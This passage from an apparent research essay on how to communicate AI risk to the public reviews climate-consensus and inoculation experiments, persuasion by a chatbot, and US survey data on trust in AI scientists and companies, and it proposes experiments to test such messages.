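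AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* argues that the people best placed to judge the risk include AI researchers, forecasting experts and specialists in AI risk, and that the median member of these groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4 to 5 percent. This tells people how likely experts think a catastrophe is, rather than how many experts are worried.

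In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments. Grace and Young found this interesting because people who worry about AI constantly use that argument in public.

The argument may have failed as a warning because participants believed it. Before reading anything, they put the chance of disaster at 24 percent on average, with a median of 11 percent. Someone who believes the chance is 24 percent and who trusts experts should become less worried on learning that the typical expert puts it at 5 percent at most.

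The poll is too small to prove this. It split 500 people among eleven arguments, so only about 45 people read each one. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music, yet people rated it the third most compelling reason to think AI threatens humanity. Answers also depended on whether people used a slider, a text box or a set of buttons. The ranking of the arguments could easily change in a second poll. Still, the problem it illustrates follows from arithmetic, and a campaigner can check for it before spending any money.

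### What a message of partial agreement might do

Landrum and Slater, who review the dispute over the gateway belief model, think it is natural for climate scientists to want to correct the record, since the basic question is settled. On AI, accurate figures for expert agreement are lower, and the questions behind them are more varied. A message of partial agreement could therefore shift beliefs in either direction.

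Assume that people who read a figure move some fraction $w$ of the way from their own guess towards it:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + w \times (\text{stated figure} - \text{old estimate}).$$

In 2023, 70 percent of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Suppose a message states that figure and $w$ is 0.6, so people move 60 percent of the way from their own guess to the stated figure. Someone who had guessed 50 percent would move up to 62, while someone who had guessed 85 percent would move down to 76. Whether the message raises perceived consensus therefore depends on what the audience believed beforehand, and campaigners should ask about those beliefs before sending it. They have little need to ask when the figure is 97 percent, because no guess can be much higher.

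The second message in the 27-country experiment, that 88 percent of IPCC authors see a crisis, used a figure below 97 percent. People who read it raised their estimates of that agreement by 0.23 standard deviations and became more confident in those estimates. But they were no more likely than readers of the classic message to believe that climate change is a crisis, to worry about it or to support action.

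*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* offers two explanations. One is that people had little to learn, because they had already guessed 84 percent on average. The other is that 88 percent may not be enough to convince anyone, because earlier experiments found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can weaken a message. If the second explanation is right, 70 percent agreement is a poor basis for a campaign.

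That conclusion may be too pessimistic for messages about danger. A worried minority of experts can be reason enough to take care when the question is whether something is safe, even though it is reasonable to wait when scientists disagree about whether something is true. If three out of ten engineers thought a bridge might collapse, most people wouldn't drive over it. People might treat experts on AI the same way, especially if the message said that even many optimistic experts want more work on safety. Or they might hear "experts disagree" and stop listening. An experiment could test this fairly easily by describing the same survey result to one group as a disagreement about facts and to another as a disagreement about safety.

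Campaigners and their opponents can also each choose accurate figures that suit their case. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 78 percent of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the survey that Karanam worked on, 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. If the gateway belief model is right, hearing the first figure should raise public concern and hearing the second should lower it.

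The subject of the message also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Citing expert agreement might strengthen a weak theme, but it might do more for a theme people already care about, if experts do agree on it.

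A proper test would give different groups the 70 percent figure, the 5 percent median, both figures together or neither, after asking everyone what they thought experts believed. It would also need to be very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, that is about 390 people. For the effect of 0.05 that the classic climate message had on worry, it is almost 6,300, and for the 0.02 it had on support, more than 39,000. With a thousand people in each group, researchers could learn a good deal about how the figures change perceived consensus. But if they then found no significant effect on support for AI policy, the true effect might still be as large as any that the climate experiment found on belief or worry.

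## What happens when a rebuttal follows, and whether forewarning helps

Most experiments on consensus messages measure people's opinions before anyone has contradicted the message. Dan Kahan considered this a serious flaw, because climate campaigners rarely speak unopposed. In 2017 the researchers he was arguing with ran an experiment that included a reply from the other side.

### A consensus message meets a petition

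In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues looked for a strong attack on the climate consensus by showing six common sceptical claims to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The claim that scientists disagree was the most familiar and the most convincing. The Oregon Petition, a real campaign, supports that claim with more than 31,000 signatures from American "scientists". But anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign, and more than 99 percent of the signatories had no expertise in climate science (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, 2017).

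In the main experiment, 2,167 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They then read one or more messages, or did a word puzzle, and estimated again.

| What people read | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate | 72.2 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| Consensus message | 70.6 | 90.3 | +19.7 |
| Petition | 72.0 | 63.1 | −9.0 |
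| Consensus message, then petition | 73.5 | 73.0 | −0.5 |
| Consensus message, short forewarning, then petition | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, short and detailed forewarnings, then petition | 71.2 | 83.9 | +12.7 |

On its own, the petition lowered estimates by nine points. When it followed the consensus message, it erased that message's gain of about 20 points, leaving estimates where they started. Estimates had more room to fall after rising to 90 percent, and some people may have decided that the two messages cancelled out.

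The forewarnings preserved part of the gain. In the short version, people read that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to make scientists seem divided, and that climate scientists hardly disagree at all about the human cause. This preserved about a third of the gain. The detailed version added facts about the petition, for example that the signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and preserved about two thirds.

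This is weaker evidence for forewarning than it looks. The short forewarning repeated the consensus message, so people in that group read twice that scientists agree, and the repetition may explain part of the effect. Participants also gave both estimates in one sitting. The estimates changed a lot, but people's own beliefs about climate change and their worry barely changed in any group. This gives little support to the gateway belief model, which predicts that better estimates will change other opinions too.

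Among people who had read the consensus message, the petition also swayed Republicans more. They finished eight points below where they had started, while Democrats and independents finished about where they had started. With the detailed forewarning, Republicans gained 11 points, nearly as much as everyone else. These figures are rough because there were only 390 Republicans across all six groups.

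### How inoculation should work

The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory of inoculation in the early 1960s. When people hear that a misleading argument is coming, they expect somebody to try to fool them. Psychologists call this *threat*, and it should motivate people to defend themselves. The *refutation* then gives them an answer to the argument. In most experiments people only read a refutation, but those who practise by writing their own counter-arguments should become more resistant.

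*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that an inoculation message usually consists of a threat and a refutation. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* explains that many people use "prebunking" more loosely, to include warnings and labels that refute nothing. A warning alone can make someone distrust a message without giving them any reason to think it is false.

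### Repeating the climate experiments

Attempts to repeat the 2017 experiment have had mixed results. A preregistered replication with 792 people, also titled *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, found that the consensus message again raised people's estimates, and so did a forewarning followed by misinformation. But the forewarning did not counteract the misinformation any better than the consensus message alone.

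Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020), in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, had more success. They waited a week before showing people the misinformation. By then the effect of the consensus message had partly faded, but the forewarning still protected people. This is encouraging, since rebuttals seldom arrive within minutes of a warning. However, van der Linden also led the original study, and the result would be more convincing if an independent team replicated it.

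Cook and colleagues tested false balance, the subtler kind of misinformation that worried Seth Baum. They showed some of their 714 American participants a news article that presented mainstream climate scientists and contrarians as equals. The control group estimated scientific agreement at 68.9 percent on average, compared with 63.5 percent among people who read only the article. A third group read the article after learning how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Their average was 70.0 percent, so the forewarning prevented the drop.

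A plain consensus message before the article did much better, raising the average to 86.1 percent. People who read both the consensus message and the forewarning averaged 83.9 percent, so the forewarning added nothing. But the consensus message alone had failed in the experiment with the petition. Cook and colleagues suggest the results differed because the petition directly denied the consensus, while the article only implied that scientists disagree.

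Campaigners can't simply reuse the climate forewarning about fake debates for AI. The climate article was misleading because about 97 percent of climate scientists were on one side. AI researchers are much more divided about the risk of catastrophe. An article that gives both sides equal space may describe researchers' views fairly well, and telling readers that the debate is fake would misinform them.

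Combining a consensus message with a forewarning can still be worthwhile where experts do agree. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarises an experiment on some 13,000 Americans in which the most successful messages combined the two. The result doesn't show how much the forewarning contributed, and none of the messages tested increased donations to environmental causes.

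### Twenty false claims in a row

People who follow a dispute online see more than one rebuttal. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) therefore used 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy. Of the 6,816 participants, some read one of six forewarnings before the tweets, some read the tweets without a forewarning, and some read no tweets.

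All six began by warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics. One then described the scientific consensus, and another explained why climate scientists deserve trust. The others admitted the costs of climate action, appealed to moral duty, asked people to consider whether each claim was accurate, or described pleasant ways to help the climate, such as cycling.

People who read the tweets without a forewarning felt about eight points worse about climate action, on a scale where 50 was neutral. They also believed less strongly in climate change and did less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. The six forewarnings hardly helped. The best one, about pleasant ways to help the climate, recovered somewhere between 0.3 and 4.5 of the eight points. None of the six measurably protected belief in climate change.

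In an unplanned analysis, Spampatti and colleagues looked only at the first tweet. Five of the six forewarnings seemed to protect people's feelings against it, so the protection may have been real but short-lived. Earlier experiments usually tested a single piece of misinformation, so they could have missed any fading.

The forewarnings may also have been too general. In the 2017 experiment, people learned what was wrong with the petition they were about to read. In Spampatti and colleagues' experiment, they read, for example, that climate scientists agree, and then saw tweets about electricity prices and lost jobs. Spampatti and colleagues checked whether forewarnings worked better against tweets on the same theme and found no sign that they did. But even a forewarning on the same theme didn't refute the individual claims. The consensus forewarning also didn't make people more motivated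 to resist persuasion, which is the first step of inoculation.

If protection fades this quickly, a campaigner with room for only one paragraph should probably address the false claim that people are most likely to hear.

### Specific claims and general techniques

A forewarning can refute a specific claim, as the facts about the Oregon Petition did, or explain a technique used to mislead people on many subjects. Cook and colleagues tested the second kind in another experiment, with 392 Americans. They explained the use of "fake experts" with an old cigarette advertisement that cited the approval of 20,679 physicians. They said that people used similar tactics in the climate debate, but didn't name the petition that some participants were about to read.

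People who read neither the petition nor the forewarning estimated scientific agreement at 54.5 percent on average. The average estimate was 44.5 percent among those who read only the petition, and 51.6 percent among those who read the forewarning first. The petition had the most effect on strong supporters of free markets, and the forewarning removed that difference.

People who read the forewarning but not the petition averaged 50.4 percent, about four points below the control group. The groups had only about 100 people each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But this side effect is worth looking for, because learning about fake experts might make people doubt real ones.

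Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated this experiment with 629 people in Germany. Neither the petition nor the forewarning had much effect. Most participants had university degrees, and on average they already accepted human-caused climate change, so the petition did little damage for the forewarning to prevent.

Some evidence suggests that forewarning people about dubious experts affects what they choose to read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) tested this on climate change and the safety of genetically modified food, and found that forewarning made people less likely to click on unreliable headlines.

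Teaching techniques has an advantage because nobody can prepare the public for every false claim. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* notes that people now produce misinformation too fast for that. Some protection against one claim may also extend to related claims, which *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls an "umbrella" effect.

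The disadvantage is that honest people use many of the same techniques. A forewarning about long lists of signatures from non-experts applies to the Oregon Petition, but it also applies to the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which was open to anyone and signed by Prince Harry. Someone who had learned to distrust such lists might dismiss the statement without noticing that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed it too. A specific forewarning is less likely to have this effect, because facts about who signed the Oregon Petition aren't evidence of who signed the statement on superintelligence.

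### Correcting false claims afterwards

Even people who accept a correction may still rely on the false claim, as they did in the experiments about a fire. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. A warning before the false claim reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which a warning that explained the effect worked better than a vague warning that people sometimes publish facts without checking them.

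Few experiments have compared forewarning with correction directly, and their results conflict. Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis favoured correction, but it included only six results on forewarning, compared with 56 on correction. Spampatti and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis that found no significant effect from correcting misinformation about science. The results varied widely between studies, and corrections seemed least effective on polarised subjects like climate change.

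Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, found that forewarned people relied less on a false claim when the later correction came from a highly credible source. Without forewarning, the source's credibility made no difference. Forewarning may therefore help partly by making people pay more attention to who is making the correction.

Some campaigners used to avoid corrections because they feared a backfire effect. In 2017, Cook and colleagues took this danger seriously, citing a study in which conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Later research has been reassuring. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, no form of correction made people believe common vaccine myths more, either immediately or a week later, even among parents. The forewarnings in the 12-country experiment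 didn't backfire either.

Campaigners therefore have little reason to leave a false claim about AI uncorrected. They will often have to correct it after people have heard it, because nobody can forewarn people about a claim that has only just been made up.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Researchers who only count how many false claims people believe can mistake suspicion for good judgement, because a person who rejects every claim will never believe a false one. To measure discernment, they also have to ask about true claims.

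Suppose people judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Before training, they accept 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. Afterwards, they accept 55 true claims and 25 false ones. The training looks effective if you count only the false claims, but people accept 15 fewer of both kinds. They make 130 correct judgements before training, by accepting 70 true claims and rejecting 60 false ones, and 130 afterwards, by accepting 55 and rejecting 75.

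Psychologists often measure discernment with a statistic called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims that people accept and $F$ is the share of false claims they accept. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who can't tell true from false has a $d'$ of zero. In this example,

$$\text{before: } d' = 0.524 - (-0.253) \approx 0.78$$

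$$\text{after: } d' = 0.126 - (-0.674) \approx 0.80.$$

Discernment has hardly changed, and people have mainly become more sceptical. If they had still accepted 70 true claims but only 25 false ones, $d'$ would have risen to 1.20.

Whether extra scepticism does harm depends on what people usually read. If 90 of every 100 claims they read are true, the training in the example cuts their correct judgements from 69 to 57. If 90 are false, the training raises correct judgements from 61 to 73. The same training could therefore harm someone who reads a careful newspaper and help someone who gets their news from a conspiracy forum.

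Researchers disagree about whether forewarning makes people better at spotting manipulation or more suspicious in general. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, which found that inoculation helps people pick out manipulative content without making them unduly suspicious of credible content. Spampatti and colleagues cite studies in which forewarning seemed to make people more inclined to call any statement false. *Blueprint of a smokescreen* cites reviews by Banas and Rains and by Lu and colleagues as evidence that forewarning and correction can help, and work by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues and by Chan and Albarracín as reasons for doubt.

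Part of the disagreement may arise because manipulative claims aren't always false. For example, "Rising seas will drown your children's future" is manipulative even if the seas are rising. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2024 that forewarning improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

The 12-country experiment had similar results. Participants judged 20 true and false headlines about climate change. Of the six forewarnings tested, only the one that asked people to consider accuracy made them better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. None made people more inclined to call everything false. On this evidence, forewarning needn't make people cynical, but teaching them to spot manipulation is not enough to help them recognise the truth.

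#### The Instagram study

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden and colleagues tested a 19-second advertisement on Instagram in February 2025. It warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation and used a fake headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as an example. The advertisement reached 375,597 people. Between one and ten days later, some of them saw a quiz on whether a different headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma.

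Of the people who had watched the advertisement, 59.6 percent correctly chose fearmongering in a quiz, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent. The gap was still more than 20 points, though the second quiz probably reached different people.

Those are large differences for such a short video, but the two groups weren't really comparable. In the treated group, only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement could take the quiz. Just 12 percent of those it reached had watched that much, and they were probably more interested in the subject to begin with. The control group wasn't filtered this way. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months instead, which is a much smaller problem. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited answered the quiz. Google, which has run similar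 campaigns of its own, paid for the study.

An earlier randomised experiment on YouTube found an improvement of only about 5 to 10 percent, which may be closer to what such a video achieves. Even that could be worthwhile, since showing the Instagram advertisement a thousand times cost $8.25.

The quiz had one question, about a manipulative headline. People didn't have to judge an honest headline, so the study can't show whether they had become better at telling manipulative headlines from honest ones or just more inclined to see fearmongering. It also didn't measure whether they believed the headline.

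### When a warning protects a mistake

Forewarning can also keep people from accepting what experts say. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, showed this in an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for US citizens. They discussed it with ChatGPT, which had been told to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

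Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also described donations and remarks by Sam Altman that favoured that party, and included a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. The facts and photographs were genuine.

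With no warning, the chatbot reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The shorter warning cut the effect by 23 percent, and the general notice about bias made no difference. The share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34 percent without a warning to 22 percent after the stronger one.

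The conversations help explain why. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. This resembles what inoculation theory predicts, but nobody had given them a counter-argument. They felt threatened by a biased source and came up with their own replies, even though the warning hadn't shown that anything ChatGPT told them about economics was wrong. Still, nearly three quarters of the chatbot's effect survived, so an accurate argument can remain fairly persuasive even after an attack on its source.

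The experiment was about AI as a source of information on economics, not about the dangers of AI. But people use similar attacks in the dispute over AI risk, as David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts did after Jacob Coxon's resignation. If their listeners responded as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did, they would find later warnings less convincing, including accurate ones. A campaigner who says that industry money is behind every rebuttal could likewise make accurate rebuttals less convincing.

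### A test for AI

Research on climate change can't settle whether forewarning would protect a message about AI, because climate campaigners can cite near-total expert agreement, which AI campaigners lack. Opponents of AI campaigners also have accurate rebuttals, such as the median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. A forewarning about AI should protect people from false rebuttals but still let accurate ones change their minds.

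A *factorial experiment*, which tests every combination of several messages, could check this. Researchers would randomly vary three things:

- **Expert message:** people read that 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority but disagreed about the chance of catastrophe, or they read nothing about experts.
- **Forewarning:** people read a refutation of a false claim they may soon meet, or a neutral text of the same length.
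- **Rebuttal:** people read nothing further, or the false claim that no head of a major AI company signed a warning about extinction, or the accurate statement that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 percent.

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 groups. Suppose that, without forewarning, each rebuttal lowers people's worry about AI by ten points. The invented figures below show how a forewarning that improves judgement would differ from one that only spreads suspicion.

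| | Effect of false rebuttal on worry | Effect of accurate rebuttal on worry |
|---|---|---|
| No forewarning | −10 | −10 |
| Forewarning that improves judgement | −3 | −10 |
| Forewarning that spreads suspicion | −3 | −3 |

The experiments with the Oregon Petition measured only the outcome in the first column, where the two forewarnings look identical. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare how much the forewarning changes the effect of each rebuttal. That comparison uses four groups instead of two, so each group has to be twice as large. Researchers would need about 785 people in each group, and about 9,400 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

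The researchers should also ask all participants to judge equal numbers of true and false claims from both sides of the AI dispute. Some participants should see the rebuttal a week later, and others should see several rebuttals in a row, because protection in the climate experiments seemed to last through a week's delay but not through repeated false claims.

### What campaigners can fairly refute in advance

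Even if forewarning passed this test, campaigners could fairly use it only against claims that the record contradicts. They can still argue against the opinion that the danger is exaggerated, but they should present the strongest case for that opinion, not the weakened version that inoculation uses.

Forewarning about techniques is harder to use fairly, because the choice of technique can decide which side looks dishonest. A lesson about manufactured doubt makes people suspicious of those who play down AI risk, and a lesson about fearmongering makes them suspicious of those who warn about it. In the Instagram study, van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being misleading, but they argue that people can present the same facts without exploiting emotions. That is much easier with a topic like yoga than with human extinction, which is frightening however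 calmly someone describes it.

An experiment on climate change shows how forewarning could work against warnings about AI risk. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) forewarned people about extreme portrayals of climate change on social media. In a sample of 521 people, this made such posts seem more manipulative by 0.68 standard deviations, a much larger effect than most consensus messages have on belief or worry. The effect was specific to the extreme posts, so the forewarning did more than make people suspicious of posts in general.

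But climate scientists know enough to say which portrayals go beyond the evidence, and nobody can yet do this for most AI forecasts. A similar forewarning about "AI doom" might make Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" seem manipulative, whether or not he turns out to be right.

A fair forewarning about AI could correct false claims on both sides: "You may hear that AI researchers see nothing to worry about, or that most of them expect extinction. A 2023 survey contradicts both. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 percent, and 70 percent wanted safety research to have more priority." Some campaigners won't want to mention the 5 percent, but their opponents are likely to quote it anyway. People who first heard it from the campaigners will have less reason to feel misled.

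## Trust in AI scientists and companies, compared with other disputed sciences

People judge a warning partly by who gives it. Similarly, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT was biased. Warnings about AI pose an unusual difficulty because many of the people who give them also build the technology.

### How Americans see AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. A representative panel of US adults rated climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). About half of the participants rated each group, so the AI scores come from roughly 800 people a year.

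The questionnaire's 13 items measure five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their own errors, and whether their work brings benefits. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favourable. A low score on "avoid unintended consequences" therefore means that many people think the science causes them.

| Factor | Item | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate, 2023 |
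|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| | Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudent | Don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| | Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| | Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased | Give unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| | Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
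| Self-correcting | Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| | Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Beneficial | Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| | Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Americans rated AI scientists below scientists in general on all 13 items. The overall rating didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though more people had tried AI by 2025, so the low scores probably reflect more than unfamiliarity with AI. Americans still rated AI scientists as fairly competent. They considered them about as good as climate scientists at catching mistakes and slightly more likely to do work that benefits "people like me".

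In 2024, the survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 59 percent of people agreed that scientists are trustworthy. 54 percent said so of climate scientists, but only 28 percent said so of AI scientists. Twelve percent had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the interest of people like them, compared with 39 percent for climate scientists.

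Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to unintended consequences, which received the lowest AI score in both years. Trustworthiness seems at least as important, because AI scientists scored 0.59 points below scientists in general on that item, compared with 0.52 on unintended consequences. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would presumably agree that AI science has unintended consequences, so someone who believed them would give AI scientists a low score on that item. A low trustworthiness score is a bigger problem for them, though the survey can't show whether people had in mind academics like Bengio or engineers at a technology company.

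Low trust may also matter less for AI than for climate science. Walter and colleagues asked people whether the federal government should fund research in each field. Credibility was the best predictor of their answers for climate science, while perceived benefit was the best predictor for AI in 2025. All the factors together with political ideology explained only 20 percent of the variation in support for funding AI research, compared with 61 percent for climate science. People can therefore distrust AI scientists and still want the government to fund their work. The survey didn't ask about regulation, and support for it may have different causes.

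### Trust in companies and their leaders

Americans have little confidence in AI companies either. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Eight percent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, the same share as in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026, detailed results).

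The newest figure is for technology company leaders in general. In November 2026, 33 percent of Americans had confidence in them to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). In an earlier Pew survey, 77 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists (Pew Research Center, *Americans' confidence in scientists*). Amodei has a doctorate in physics and runs a company, so it matters a good deal whether a listener sees him as a scientist or a chief executive.

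Opinion of AI companies seems to be worse still in closely contested congressional districts. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that in July, 23 percent of people there viewed AI companies favourably and 65 percent unfavourably. The same share agreed that AI chief executives belong to "a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products. That wording is strong enough to influence people's answers, and Navigator also advises on political messages, so the favourability figures are safer to rely on.

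People dislike AI companies more than they dislike AI. In early October, three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, 46 percent of Americans viewed AI itself favourably and 45 percent unfavourably (Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026)). These figures are national, so they aren't strictly comparable with those from contested districts.

Distrust of technology leaders harms both sides of the dispute. Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, and in December 2025, 31 percent of Americans viewed him favourably and 52 percent unfavourably. If he says the danger is exaggerated, many listeners will doubt him for the same reason they doubt Amodei.

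### Whether the parties have moved apart

In Walter and colleagues' survey, liberals rated climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general more highly than conservatives did, but the gap was smallest for AI. On the five-point scale, the gap was 1.32 points for climate science in 2023 and 0.85 for science in general in 2025. For AI it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in ratings of climate science, 17 percent for science in general and 2 percent for AI. People who followed Fox News more rated climate science lower, even after accounting for ideology, but by 2025 there was no clear link between watching Fox and views of AI science.

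Democrats and Republicans also rated AI's risks similarly in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 27 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought it very or extremely beneficial. They differed more over federal funding for AI research, which 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supported.

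Views of the companies have since become more partisan. In August 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53 percent for Republicans and 65 percent for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The national figure was 59 percent both times because the two changes cancelled out.

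Part of the reason is probably who holds the White House. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more sharply in the same period. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The Harris Poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies, found that technology companies had better reputations among Republicans than among Democrats, the reverse of a decade ago. It links Republicans' greater trust in AI companies to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI.

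The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic was an exception, with a partisan gap of one point. Earlier in the year, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company wouldn't allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. That fits the idea that Republicans' trust in a company depends partly on its relationship with the president. But each company's score came from only about 325 people, all of whom said they were familiar with it, so the gap could easily be several points in the wider public.

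Opinion about the danger may be dividing by party too. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). That gap is 24 points, while the Wisconsin survey's was two, though the surveys' different wording could explain some of the difference. Another survey, from June and July 2026, found a gap of only five points, with 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expecting AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Majorities of both parties in that survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

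The division between the parties has therefore grown since Walter and colleagues' last survey, most clearly over companies. The newer surveys don't show whether it has also grown over AI scientists.

### Why distrust can make a warning more or less credible

When the head of an AI company says his product could kill people, someone who distrusts AI companies might think he is exaggerating to make the product sound powerful or to get rules that keep out competitors. Or they might think that a man who cares mainly about profit would say this only if it were true. Courts use similar reasoning when they accept a statement as evidence because it damaged the person who made it.

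Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the two reactions depend on. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ that an insider warns about it. Then

$$P(D\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)+P(W\mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

With invented numbers, suppose that the woman first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and that an insider would then warn 60 percent of the time. She also thinks that insiders would warn 30 percent of the time if there was no danger, because warnings advertise how powerful the technology is. After hearing a warning, she should believe in the danger with probability

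$$\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.9}=\frac{0.06}{0.33}\approx 18\%.$$

If she thinks insiders would warn only 5 percent of the time without a danger, the answer is

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1+0.05\times 0.9}=\frac{0.06}{0.105}\approx 57\%.$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous, and insiders warn about 60 of them. At the higher false-alarm rate, insiders also warn about 270 of the 900 safe ones, so most warnings are false. At the lower rate, they warn about only 45 safe ones, so most warnings are true.

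How much a warning should change someone's belief depends on how much likelier they think the warning is when the danger is real. A cynic who thinks insiders would warn just as often either way should stay at 10 percent. Suppose another cynic expects companies to hide their problems, and thinks they would warn 20 percent of the time if the danger was real and 1 percent of the time if it wasn't. A warning should raise his belief from 10 to 69 percent, further than in either of the woman's cases, although he trusts the companies least. A survey that asks only whether people trust AI companies can't be used to distinguish these two cynics.

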